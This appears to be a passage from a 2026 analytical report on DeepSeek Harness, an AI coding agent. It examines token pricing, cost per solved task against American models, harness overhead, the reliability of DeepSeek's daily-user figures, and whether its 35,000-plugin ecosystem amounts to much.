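| V4-Flash, after the increase | 0.007 / 0.014 | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 1.32 |
| V4.1-Flash | 0.003 / 0.006 | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 1.20 |
| V4-Pro, mid-August | 0.003625 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
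| V4-Pro, after the increase | 0.022 / 0.044 | 0.66 / 1.32 | 1.98 / 3.96 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.10 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.40 | 8 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.40 (assumed) | 4 | 20 |

The OpenAI prices are converted from Codex credits. For Opus, the table assumes that cached input costs a tenth of new input.

DeepSeek also planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September but dropped the plan before then, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). V4-Pro therefore remains available at the higher price, though programmers have little reason to choose it. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash scored 74.2 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE and V4-Pro scored 62.7. V4-Pro did better on some knowledge tests.

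### A day's bill for 60 million tokens

Suppose someone uses 60 million tokens in a day, roughly the average per user implied by DeepSeek's November figures. Assume that 95% is cached input, 4.5% new input and 0.5% output, which makes 57 million, 2.7 million and 0.3 million tokens. At V4-Flash's mid-August prices, the bill is

57 × $0.0028 + 2.7 × $0.14 + 0.3 × $0.28 = $0.62

The new input costs more in total than the cached input, although there is only about a twentieth as much of it. In the second column below, the cached share falls to 80%, new input rises to 19.5% and output stays the same.

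| Model | 95% cached | 80% cached |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, mid-August | $0.62 | $1.86 |
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.76 | $2.08 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | $1.51 | $4.16 |
| V4-Pro, off-peak | $3.63 | $9.37 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.99 | $1.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $14.10 | $31.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $39.60 | $72.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $56.40 | $124.80 |

Twenty-two working days like this would cost about $17 with V4.1-Flash off-peak, less than the cheapest plan that includes Claude Code, and about $870 with Opus at API rates. A $100 Max plan would cost this person far less than Opus at API rates if its limits allowed that much work.

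V4.1-Flash's bill almost triples when the cached share of input falls to 80%, while the bill for Opus nearly doubles, because DeepSeek gives a bigger discount on cached input.

GPT-6 Luna costs less than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at peak times, and at the lower cached share it costs less off-peak too. DeepSeek's price advantage is over the stronger American models, which are worth the extra cost only if they do better work.

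### The cost of a solved task

Models need different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each attempt from its token use and list prices. The table covers their 45 hard tasks and converts yuan at 7 to the dollar. The cost per solved task is the cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that passed.

| Harness | V4.1-Flash, per attempt | V4.1-Flash, per solved task | Opus 5.5, per attempt | Opus 5.5, per solved task |
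|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $0.04 | $0.08 | $0.42 | $0.53 |
| mini-SWE-agent | $0.05 | $0.11 | $0.39 | $0.47 |
| OpenCode | $0.06 | $0.10 | $0.39 | $0.46 |

In Claude Code, an attempt with V4.1-Flash cost 0.31 yuan, and 52% of attempts passed. Opus cost more than nine times as much per attempt but passed 80%, so it cost about six times as much per solved task. The true gap may be larger, because Liu and Han priced V4.1-Flash at the higher rates of the old V4-Flash.

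Opus costs 26 to 52 times as much as V4.1-Flash for the same tokens in the daily example, so it must have used far fewer tokens per attempt. New models can also cut the cost of a task without a lower price per token. V4-Flash cost 0.98 yuan per attempt in Claude Code, over three times as much as V4.1-Flash at the same rates. Similarly, Opus 5 solved about as many tasks as Opus 5.5 but cost more, at $1.51 to $1.83 per attempt.

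### When the more expensive model is the better buy

The cost per solved task treats failures as harmless, but someone has to notice a failed repair and deal with it. Let L be the cost of doing so, in dollars. The expected cost of a task in Claude Code is then

- V4.1-Flash: 0.044 + 0.478 × L
- Opus 5.5: 0.42 + 0.20 × L

The average cost per task is the same with both models when L, the cost of a failed task, is about $1.35, or 81 seconds of work for a programmer who costs $60 an hour. The hard tasks should each take a person more than an hour, so Opus is much cheaper if the programmer has to do the failed ones by hand. The average cost per task would then be at least $12 with Opus and at least $29 with V4.1-Flash.

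The result may be similar for easier work. On the 447 easier tasks, V4.1-Flash cost 2 cents per attempt in Claude Code, and its pass rate was about 11 points below Opus's. Liu and Han don't give Opus's cost on these tasks, but if it fell in the same proportion, the break-even point would be about $1.60.

Running the cheap model again doesn't help much, because it tends to fail at the same tasks. The results of two runs typically differ on about six of the 45 hard tasks, and the second run solves only about half of those. A second attempt would therefore solve roughly three more tasks, while Opus solves about twelve more.

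A better way to save money is to start with V4.1-Flash and send only the failures to Opus. This would cost about 25 cents per task instead of 42, and should solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone. The actual cost would be somewhat higher, since the tasks V4.1-Flash fails probably take Opus longer than average. This approach also requires a reliable automatic check. The benchmark has one, but in everyday work a programmer often has to read the code to tell whether a repair is right, and that alone can take more than 81 seconds.

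V4.1-Flash is the better buy when failures are easy to detect and tolerate, such as when an agent sorts thousands of files or drafts something a person will rewrite anyway. It is also the obvious choice for tasks it nearly always gets right.

### Why the harness changes the bill

The choice of harness can greatly affect cost even when it makes no detectable difference to the pass rate. With Opus on the hard tasks, the most expensive of the three harnesses cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the most expensive harness cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in one run and 4 times as much in the other.

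Liu and Han trace the differences to three things: the fixed instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends at every step, how much it keeps in the history, and how many steps the model takes. With GLM-5.3-Flash, all three were higher in Claude Code than in OpenCode:

| Average with GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions and tools (tokens) | 16,600 | 800 | 7,000 |
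| Input per step (tokens) | 75,300 | 45,900 | 35,000 |
| Steps per attempt | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Total input per attempt (tokens) | 6.6 million | 3.7 million | 1.9 million |

Most of Claude Code's extra input per step comes from the history rather than the fixed instructions. Claude Code appears to keep the model's earlier reasoning and resend it at each step. It also waits longer before shortening the history. The extra tokens did not detectably increase the number of passes. A solved task cost 61 cents in Claude Code and 19 cents in OpenCode.

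With V4-Flash, the number of steps mattered more. Mini-SWE-agent sends very little fixed text, but the model took 141 steps in it and 104 in Claude Code. Each step added about 1,000 tokens to the history in mini-SWE-agent and 1,300 in Claude Code. By the formula in the first section, this comes to about 10.4 million input tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 8.8 million in Claude Code, so the simplest harness used the most tokens. The bills were almost the same, at 1.02 and 0.98 yuan, because nearly all the input was cached.

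In a single run on the hard tasks, DeepSeek Harness with V4-Flash took 111 steps and cost 1.04 yuan, or about 15 cents, per attempt. With the same model, Claude Code cost 14 cents and OpenCode cost 9. One run isn't enough to establish a one-cent difference between DeepSeek Harness and Claude Code. If people switch from Claude Code with Opus to DeepSeek Harness with a DeepSeek model, the savings would probably come from the model, and they could get most of them by using that model in Claude Code.

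## How many people use DeepSeek Harness?

DeepSeek counted 1.54 million daily users of DeepSeek Harness in early November 2026, nearly six times as many as five weeks earlier. No outsider has audited the figure, and it leaves out everyone who uses the program without DeepSeek's service. Codex is clearly bigger. OpenAI's coding and work agents together had about 20 million weekly users in August. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a recent total for Claude Code.

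### What DeepSeek counted

Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* gives three figures, each for the week ending on the date shown.

| Week ending | Daily users | Growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 271,000 | – |
| 7 October | 429,000 | 58% in one week |
| 4 November | 1,540,000 | 259% in four weeks, or about 38% a week |

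The DeepSeek Harness team published the data in China on the evening of 5 November, and *DeepSeek Harness 官宣日活达154万，日消耗92 万亿Token* (刘, 2026) reported it that night. The company repeated the main figures on X on 8 November, and Bloomberg's story followed. No newer count seems to have appeared by early December.

Sources disagree about what the last figure measures. 钛媒体 reports that in DeepSeek's data, the September figure is a seven-day average but the November figure is for 4 November alone. That was a Wednesday, and people probably use a work tool more on weekdays than at weekends. If weekend use were half of weekday use, 1.54 million on a weekday would mean a seven-day average of about 1.32 million, and growth since September would be 4.9-fold instead of 5.7-fold.

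Most of the growth came after DeepSeek released the desktop app on 29 September. The app was available for only two days of the first week, so the 271,000 figure mostly reflects people willing to start the program with a typed command. Usage rose by 58% in the second week, even though most offices in China close for the National Day holiday then, which suggests that the app attracted many people quickly. Some of the later growth must have come from people going back to work. Codex also grew quickly after its desktop app came out in February, with weekly users increasing more than sixfold in four months, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

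The free credit for new desktop users may have helped too. By the estimate in the first section, the 6 yuan buys about 122 million tokens, which the average user would use in two days. Some of the people in the November count may have been trying the program out, and a daily count can't show how many came back.

### Who is missing from the count

DeepSeek counted only people who use its official API. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026) points out that the same limit applies to the token figure. Both figures leave out people who run Claude in DeepSeek Harness, get V4-Pro from DeepInfra, or run V4-Flash at home. DeepSeek presumably can't see these people, since their requests never reach its servers.

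The reported definition also leaves open what someone has to do to count as active. If DeepSeek counts API keys, it would count a team that shares one key as one user and a person with separate keys for home and work as two. Someone who has scheduled a weekly summary of project notes might count as active when it runs, even if they don't open the app that day. According to Amplifying's page on DeepSeek Harness, the figures also cover work other than programming, so 1.54 million isn't a count of programmers.

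### Sixty million tokens per person

DeepSeek also reported that these users consume about 92 trillion tokens a day. Divided among 1.54 million users, that is 59.7 million tokens each. *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, gives the same estimate of roughly 60 million.

Nobody reads or writes that much in a day, but most of it is history that the harness resends at every step. If the tokens divide up in the same way as in the estimate for the 6-yuan credit, the daily 60 million consists of:

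- 59 million tokens of cached input
- 730,000 tokens of new input
- 260,000 tokens of output

So the average user's agents read and write about a million tokens of new text in total. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second, a model would need almost an hour and a half to write the output portion.

The number of steps is plausible too. Liu and Han measured an average of about 75,000 input tokens per step with GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code. At that rate, 60 million tokens is about 800 steps, which one agent would finish in a little over two hours if each step takes ten seconds. Several agents working at once would need less time. 凤凰网's *六成用户自己造插件* (2026) points out that agents can work for hours with hardly any supervision, so the user doesn't have to be there.

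Still, 60 million tokens a day is high for an average. In Liu and Han's tests, V4-Flash used roughly 9 million input tokens in Claude Code for each hard programming task. The average user of DeepSeek Harness would have to run six or seven such tasks a day to reach 60 million. Many of the people who arrived with the desktop app probably use far less, so a small group of heavy users may be raising the average. For example, if one user in ten used 400 million tokens a day, the other nine would average only 22 million.

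Tian Feng, the president of a Chinese research institute, told Global Times that the figure suggests a move from answering single questions to longer tasks that agents carry out independently, with the platform acting more like a "digital employee". The figure does support the part about longer tasks, but it is a poor measure of how much work gets done. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash used over three times as many tokens in Claude Code as in OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks. If DeepSeek changed its harness to shorten the history sooner, tokens per person could fall sharply without anyone getting less done.

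### A comparison with OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. Zhang reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in total in the week from 2 to 8 November, or 30 trillion a day. By DeepSeek's count, DeepSeek Harness uses three times as much.

This makes 92 trillion a very large number, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is ahead of Anthropic or OpenAI. Most people who use Claude Code or Codex connect directly to those companies, so OpenRouter doesn't count their tokens. The article also gives 116 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 14 trillion for American ones, which leaves 80 trillion of the total unexplained. The national figures may cover only the most popular models, but they aren't market shares in either case.

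OpenRouter's data are more useful as an outside check on DeepSeek's growth. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, the latest version of the company's cheaper model, handled 33.6 trillion tokens there in the week of 19 October and 56 trillion in the week of 2 November, an increase of two-thirds. The tokens come from all kinds of programs, so they don't confirm how many people use DeepSeek Harness, but they do show demand for the model rising quickly at a time consistent with growing Harness use.

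They also help estimate how many users DeepSeek's count misses. The model processes 56 trillion tokens a week, or 8 trillion a day. Even if all of them came from DeepSeek Harness, they would add only about 130,000 daily users, at 60 million tokens per person per day. This estimate covers one model on one service, and there is no comparable estimate for people who connect DeepSeek Harness to Claude or an OpenAI model.

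### Codex

OpenAI's agents have more users than DeepSeek Harness, though the companies count different things over different periods. Codex began 2026 with about 600,000 weekly users, according to 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). By 2 June, the date of the last figure that clearly covers Codex alone, it had more than 5 million, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers.

In July, OpenAI moved the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and similar tasks. From then on it reported a combined user total for the two products. Within days the total passed 8 million, which 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* described as weekly users. 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't specified the period or what people had to do to count as active. It was also unclear how many were existing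 ChatGPT users who had tried one of the new features for the first time.

OpenAI also encouraged the surge by resetting everyone's usage limits at several of the milestones and suspending the five-hour limit on its paid plans. Its growth, like DeepSeek's, therefore coincided with free usage.

In August, the head of Codex announced on X that Codex had passed 20 million active users. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) compares this with internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC, which showed about 20 million weekly users for the company's coding and work agents combined. The two figures are probably the same total. OpenAI's numbers are no better audited than DeepSeek's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, made this objection to an OpenAI study of how people use Codex.

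DeepSeek's figure of 1.54 million daily users is consistent with a weekly total of anywhere from 1.54 million to 10.8 million. The low end applies if the same people use the program every day, and the high end if nobody uses it more than once a week. Neither is realistic. If the average user opened the program on three days a week, the total would be about 3.6 million.

So OpenAI's agents had almost twice as many weekly users as DeepSeek Harness at the least, and more likely five or six times as many. The OpenAI figure is from August and the DeepSeek figure is from November, so any growth in OpenAI's users since August would widen the gap.

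However, DeepSeek Harness reached its total faster. It had 1.54 million daily users less than three months after its launch, while Codex had about 600,000 weekly users after more than eight months. DeepSeek had an easier start, because by August 2026 millions of people already knew what a coding agent was.

### Claude Code

There is much less evidence on how many people use Claude Code. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that its number of weekly users had doubled since 1 January. 虎嗅 reported in June that Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in the first quarter, less than 25% of Claude Code's number. At 600,000 weekly users for Codex, that ratio would give Claude Code more than 2.4 million, but the article gives no source for it.

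Later figures are about growth or money. TickerTrends, a data company, estimated that Claude Code grew by 5.2% and Codex by 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August. According to 虎嗅, Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic had 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000, presumably per year. A single customer may be a company with thousands of programmers, so the number of users can't be worked out from this figure.

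Claude Code probably still has more users than DeepSeek Harness, since it had an estimated few million weekly users early in the year and its revenue then rose more than fivefold. But revenue can also rise because each person uses the product more, and the user estimate is unreliable, so it wouldn't be very surprising if the two had similar numbers of users.

### Other Chinese work agents

Among Chinese agents for office work, DeepSeek Harness is far from the largest. QuestMobile, a research company that tracks app use, estimated monthly users for September, which Global Times quoted:

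| Product | Company | Monthly users, September |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | 32.4 million |
| Dazi | Baidu | 9.8 million |
| Qwen Office | Alibaba | 7.9 million |
| Doubao Work | ByteDance | 2.0 million |

A monthly count includes anyone who opened the app at least once in the month, so it is always higher than a daily count. If the average DeepSeek Harness user is active on six days a month, its daily figure for November would correspond to about 7.7 million monthly users, close to Qwen Office's total for September and less than a quarter of WorkBuddy's. The late September figure would correspond to only 1.4 million, fewer than Doubao Work had. Six days is a guess. With three days, both estimates would double, but WorkBuddy would still have had twice as many users.

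### Downloads and stars

Two public counters don't depend on DeepSeek's own figures. One is the download count on npm, a registry from which programmers install software packages. Amplifying recorded 826,548 downloads of DeepSeek Harness in one week in early November. It lists the same number for the latest week, the highest week and the four-week average, so this appears to be a single reading, which can't show whether downloads are growing.

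Downloads can overstate the number of users, because each update counts as another download and automatic systems may download the same package many times a day. They can also understate it, because the npm figure excludes the desktop installers, which most newcomers since September have presumably used, and copies from mirror sites, which are popular with programmers in China. Someone who installed the program in October and never updated it isn't counted in November's downloads. The npm figure is therefore compatible with 1.54 million daily users, but also with half or twice as many.

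The other measure is GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks. DeepSeek Harness had 277,376, or 15.7% of all the stars for the agents that Amplifying tracks, but only 1.4% of their npm downloads. The gap is understandable because people can star a project with one click, without installing anything, and the star remains after they lose interest. Open-source projects also get more stars because programmers often use them to follow code they want to read or build on. The star count is good evidence that DeepSeek Harness attracted a lot of attention from programmers, but it only weakly indicates daily use.

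Amplifying also looks for public code that it can attribute to each agent, which would be better evidence of real work. This doesn't work for DeepSeek Harness, because the program acts under the developer's own name and leaves no mark that Amplifying can detect.

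## Is DeepSeek building an ecosystem, as experts told Global Times?

DeepSeek is trying to build an ecosystem. By its own count, outside developers have made about 35,000 plugins for DeepSeek Harness, and it plans an official marketplace for them. But the marketplace doesn't seem to have opened, and nobody has published how many of the plugins work. Users can also keep their plugins while paying another company for the model.

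### What the experts said

Global Times published its article on 9 November 2026, the day after DeepSeek announced its figures on X. The paper belongs to People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, and tends to present Chinese technology as a national success. The article's user and plugin figures match those in other outlets, since they all come from DeepSeek. The paper's slant matters more for the article's opinions than for these figures, because the article quotes no critic of DeepSeek.

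The only named expert is Tian Feng, president of the Fast Think Institute and a former research head at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. Tian said AI companies are moving from competing on models to competing on ecosystems, meaning everything outsiders build around a product. In Tian's view, a model's strength also depends on whether people can make it part of their work and get value from it. Tian put China's AI applications in the "global first-tier" and said they have high usage and loyal users, but warned that usage can't replace profitability.

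These remarks are about the Chinese AI industry, with DeepSeek Harness as an example. The prediction about DeepSeek itself comes from unnamed experts, who expect the company to shift from competing on price to competing with OpenAI and Anthropic on the breadth of its ecosystem, if it carries out its plans for plugin authors and keeps its core users.

The article also quotes Bloomberg, which saw DeepSeek positioning itself as "an open, developer-driven agent ecosystem". According to Bloomberg, DeepSeek wants to challenge the American companies on "the breadth of applications built around its AI technology" as well as on performance and cost. This claim is more modest because it describes what DeepSeek is attempting and doesn't predict that price will matter less. 凤凰网 exaggerates the Bloomberg story in its summary, saying that the battlefield is no longer model performance.

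### The 60% figure

DeepSeek announced on 5 November that about 60% of active users had made or installed at least one third-party plugin. The 凤凰网 summary gets this wrong too, reporting that 60% of users had built their own. Most of them have probably installed plugins without making any. If the figure applies to the 1.54 million daily users, it covers about 924,000 people. Even if a different person wrote each of the 35,000 plugins, those people would make up less than 4% of that group. Some users may also have made private plugins that DeepSeek's count leaves out.

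This is still the best evidence that plugins matter to ordinary users. DeepSeek Harness had only 271,000 daily users in late September, so at least 650,000 of the 924,000 must be newer. That means at least half of the people who arrived with or after the desktop app have a third-party plugin.

The reports don't explain how DeepSeek measured this. In August, according to 虎嗅, the software sent out usage data only if users opted in, though the default may have changed since. DeepSeek could also have looked at requests to its API, which describe any tools that plugins add. It would then have missed plugins that only change the interface, such as the Pomodoro timer, so the true share would be higher. Whatever the method, one installation is a low bar, and the figure doesn't show whether people still use the plugin.

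### Has the marketplace opened?

DeepSeek is apparently not building an ecosystem, although it plans an official plugin marketplace. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) describes the marketplace as a place where developers can distribute plugins and users can find them. In late November, Amplifying's page still listed the marketplace as planned, but the site had last checked on 9 November.

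For now, the "Community plugins" link on DeepSeek's product page leads to a list of GitHub projects labeled "dsh-plugin". Outside developers have made other ways to find plugins. Composio's *Best plugins for DeepSeek Harness every developer should use in 2026* includes dsh-market, which adds a marketplace inside the app, and dsh-find-plugin, which lets the agent search GitHub and recommend plugins.

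The support programme for authors is at an even earlier stage. DeepSeek has promised to give authors tokens, hold technical discussions with them and promote their work, but so far it has only invited people to register their interest. It has also invited start-ups and larger companies to connect their products and services through plugins.

DeepSeek's larger aim, according to 凤凰网, is to make its harness the "operating system of the agent era". The harness would provide the general functions and leave specialized work to outsiders. The plugins DeepSeek showed in November fit this idea. One helps video makers with scripts, covers and storyboards, and another lets people highlight, translate and take notes on research papers as they read.

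### What the plugin count hides

Several counts of plugins have appeared since August, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Two days after launch | More than 2,000 | Plugins that developers had submitted |
| August | More than 1,100 | Plugins on a community list that users could install |
| Early September | More than 13,000 | GitHub projects with the label "dsh-plugin" |
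| 4 November | About 35,000 | "Third-party plugins", as counted by DeepSeek |

The August figures come from Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, and the September figure comes from the PyPI page for *dshpkg*, a tool that checks plugins. DeepSeek hasn't explained how it arrived at 35,000. If it also counted labelled GitHub projects, that number would include unfinished experiments, copies and abandoned work, because anyone can add the label and nobody has to remove it when a project stops working.

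Atlas Cloud claimed in August that most plugins break. In September, according to PyPI, a tracker kept by the plugin community listed 12 popular plugins that failed to install or start on recent versions of DeepSeek Harness. The community had not updated its catalogue since 26 August. The tracker presumably covered only plugins that people had reported, so 12 failures among 13,000 projects may understate the problem. However, the tool's author has an interest in making the problem look serious. Still, DeepSeek itself acknowledged in November that compatibility needed work.

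A plugin can also lose a skill without the user noticing. Rotifer, a project that helps agents find and compare capabilities, discovered that DeepSeek Harness ignores a skill file if its name or description is missing, or if the name is in the wrong format. The only sign is one line in a log, and the rest of the plugin keeps working.

Many working plugins are small. Rotifer's own plugin consists of four skill files and two configuration entries that switch on components DeepSeek supplies. None of Rotifer's code runs inside the harness. This was a sensible choice because updates to the harness can't break Rotifer's code, but the plugin still counts as one, as does a complete workbench for video makers. Other plugins fill gaps in DeepSeek's product. Composio's list includes a terminal interface and a way to mention files with the @ sign, both of which are built into Claude Code. Such plugins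 are useful, but they don't make DeepSeek's range of applications broader than Anthropic's.

Most of the 35,000 plugins probably have very few users. If each of the 924,000 people had installed one, the average plugin would have 26 users on a given day. People usually choose the same few popular plugins, so the typical one would have fewer. A count of plugins with, say, 1,000 regular users would be a much better measure of the ecosystem.

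### Why users attract authors, and authors attract users

Economists call this a network effect. Writing a plugin takes about the same effort whether ten people use it or ten thousand, so it is more worthwhile on a platform with many users. Let N be the number of users, s the share who would install the plugin, v what each installation is worth to the author, and C the cost of writing and maintaining it. The author has a reason to write it if

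N × s × v > C

Suppose a plugin costs $500 to write and maintain, and each installation is worth 10 cents to the author, perhaps because some users become customers of the author's company. The plugin needs 5,000 installations to break even, which is 1.8% of 271,000 users but only 0.3% of 1.54 million. Growth therefore makes more specialized plugins worthwhile, such as one for insurance claims. These plugins attract people who had no use for the general product, which increases the number of users again.

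The same process can run backwards. If users leave, some plugins are no longer worth maintaining. Their developers stop updating them, the next version of the harness breaks them, and the people who relied on them have a reason to leave too. DeepSeek Harness is more exposed to this than a mature product because its updates still break compatibility. Rotifer considered writing a plugin with its own code and decided this would be "a maintenance commitment measured in days".

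The numbers so far show little sign of the positive cycle. If the September and November counts are comparable, developers added about 600 plugins a day in the first three weeks and about 350 a day in the following two months, while the number of users rose nearly sixfold in the second period. A slowdown after the initial excitement is normal, and developers may need time to respond to a larger audience, but the figures don't show that the new users have attracted more developers.

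AI also reduces C. An agent can build a small plugin like the Pomodoro timer in minutes, so someone might make one even if nobody else will install it. This helps explain how a new product got 35,000 plugins so quickly. It also makes a large collection less valuable as a defence against rivals, because users of another harness can have an agent write simple plugins there too. The plugins that are hard to replace need more than code, such as access to a company's data or a security approval.

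虎嗅's example of the second kind is a sandbox that has passed a bank's security review. Agents for insurers and brokers could use it too, so its maker could earn money from one component without building a whole agent. But someone would have to pay for security reviews, compatibility tests and long-term maintenance, and these costs rise as the ecosystem becomes more open.

DeepSeek is trying to increase v, the author's benefit, through its support programme. With the mix of tokens in the cost section's daily example, a billion tokens of V4.1-Flash cost about $13 off-peak, so a token grant would pay for an author's experiments but not for months of maintenance. Promotion may be worth more to authors who have something else to sell.

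### How a free harness can sell model use

The harness and the model are complements, products that people need together. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. 钛媒体's commentary from August uses this idea to explain why DeepSeek gives its harness away:

1. Free software reduces the cost of building and running an agent.
2. More people and companies start using agents.
3. Each task takes many model calls, so demand for tokens rises for every model company.
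4. DeepSeek wins a share of this demand through the quality and price of its models.

DeepSeek doesn't need every user to choose its model. Suppose a harness restricted to DeepSeek's models would attract one million users, and an open one three million with the same average use. The open version would bring in more business if more than a third of its users paid DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own service is the default, which helps it reach that share.

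The commentary connects this to DeepSeek's peak and off-peak prices. Someone chatting with a model wants an answer immediately, but agent tasks like sorting data or preparing a regular report can often wait until night. DeepSeek Harness can schedule such tasks, which saves the user money and gives DeepSeek's computers work when demand is low.

DeepSeek hasn't said how much it earns this way, but its usage figures allow a rough estimate. If everyone used V4.1-Flash, the average user's 60 million tokens a day would cost from about $0.42, based on the estimate for the 6-yuan credit, to $1.51, based on the cost section's example at peak prices. With 1.54 million users, DeepSeek would earn $0.65–2.3 million a day, or roughly $240–850 million a year. Use of the more expensive V4-Pro would raise the total, while free credits and lower weekend use would reduce it.

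This is substantial revenue, but even the top of the range is only about 6% of Claude Code's annualized revenue, which was reportedly above $14 billion in June. DeepSeek would also earn some of its revenue without the harness, since people could use the same models in Claude Code. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the business is profitable without knowing what it costs to process 92 trillion tokens a day.

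### A channel for DeepSeek's models

The 虎嗅 essay, by an outside contributor, also argues that DeepSeek wants to sell its model, but it emphasizes control over how the model reaches users. It first rejects a popular theory that DeepSeek released the harness to collect training data. Users can keep session logs on their own computers, and work done with Claude or an OpenAI model doesn't go to DeepSeek. DeepSeek does receive what users send to its own models, but it would receive that through any other harness too. DeepSeek may still want the data, but the harness would be an odd way to collect it.

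According to the essay, DeepSeek gains a channel for distributing its models. If people could use these only in other companies' harnesses, they might have to wait for those harnesses to support a new model, and its special features might be lost when requests are converted to a common format. Users would then blame DeepSeek for poor results. With its own harness, DeepSeek can prepare the connection before it releases a model, and test details such as caching and how the model's reasoning is sent back.

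In the patent tests described earlier, V4-Pro often delivered no usable result in Codex, so poor support in a competitor's harness is a real problem. But V4-Pro did much better in Claude Code, so a competitor's harness can also work well. The programming tests don't show DeepSeek's models doing especially well in DeepSeek Harness. Having its own harness protects DeepSeek from poor support by others, but there is less evidence that it makes the models perform better.

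According to the essay, DeepSeek could later earn money from official support, private installations or certifying plugins, but plugin authors will lose interest if it charges them too soon. Another risk for them is that DeepSeek might make its own version of a successful plugin. It is too early to tell, according to the essay. In a statement quoted by 钛媒体, DeepSeek says its official packages aren't inherently more important than the community's, and that it doesn't expect the community to follow its direction.

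### Why plugins don't tie users to DeepSeek's model

Plugins can make people reluctant to leave a harness. Someone who uses dsh-mnemon, for example, builds up a searchable memory of preferences and project documents. 钛媒体 expects teams to accumulate plugins, skills and working methods too, and to keep them when they change models.

An ecosystem around the harness is a weakness as well as a strength for DeepSeek, because users are attached to the harness, which is free, but can replace the model, which DeepSeek sells. If a company has set up 20 plugins and then finds that Claude does its work better, it can change the provider in the settings and keep using the harness with all 20. DeepSeek would lose the revenue, so a successful ecosystem could help Anthropic sell Claude.

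The MIT licence weakens DeepSeek's position further. Another company could publish a modified copy of the harness with its own model as the default, and most existing plugins would probably run in it.

An official marketplace would give DeepSeek more influence over the ecosystem, as the Play Store does for Google. Android's core code is open source, but most phone makers outside China want the Play Store, which requires an agreement with Google. If DeepSeek's marketplace became the place where people find reliable plugins, a modified copy without access to it would be less attractive. But users of the official version could still choose Claude, so DeepSeek has to keep winning users through the quality and price of its models.

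### The same plugins in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code already has plugin marketplaces, so DeepSeek is catching up in this respect. For example, Upstash, which sells hosted databases, runs its own marketplace. Users add it to Claude Code with one command and install the plugin with another. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a plugin count to compare with DeepSeek's 35,000.

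The comparison would be of limited use anyway, because the same plugin can appear in several ecosystems. Upstash keeps its skills in one repository that works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and DeepSeek Harness. Rotifer uses one folder for DeepSeek Harness, Claude Code and three other tools. Sharing plugins is easy because skills and MCP connections work in much the same way across tools.

Shared plugins help DeepSeek grow quickly, since developers who already support Claude Code can add support for DeepSeek Harness with little work. But only exclusive plugins can give users a reason to prefer it. Most of these run their code inside the harness, for example to provide a different agent loop or a new part of the interface. Plugins that run inside the harness are also the hardest to write and the most likely to break after an update, and Claude Code's Mods now compete with many of them.

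DeepSeek does have an advantage in compatibility. Its harness accepts hooks written for Claude Code and Codex and can run some Mods, but neither Claude Code nor Codex runs DeepSeek's in-process plugins. If this compatibility improves, DeepSeek's users could have most of what the American ecosystems offer plus DeepSeek's own plugins, which would be stronger evidence of breadth than the number 35,000.

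### How the claims hold up

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Competition is moving from models to ecosystems | Tian | Plausible. All three harnesses support outside plugins, but the choice of model still affects results far more than the choice of harness. |
| Value depends on becoming part of people's work | Tian | Plausible. Heavy token use suggests long tasks, but doesn't measure their value. |
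| Chinese AI has high usage | Tian | Supported by the user and token figures. |
| Its users are loyal | Tian | Untested. Daily totals don't show how many people return. |
| Usage can't replace profitability | Tian | Supported. DeepSeek's usage is enormous, but its prices are so low that the revenue is probably modest. |
| DeepSeek will compete on breadth instead of price if it keeps its core users | Unnamed experts | Untested. |
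| DeepSeek is positioning itself as an open ecosystem driven by developers | Bloomberg | Supported as a description of its strategy. |

Tian's "first-tier" claim also warrants caution. It followed figures from OpenRouter, where Chinese models had handled more tokens than American ones for 28 weeks in a row. These totals leave out most use of Claude Code and Codex. They also measure demand for models, which provides little evidence of what applications people have built with them.

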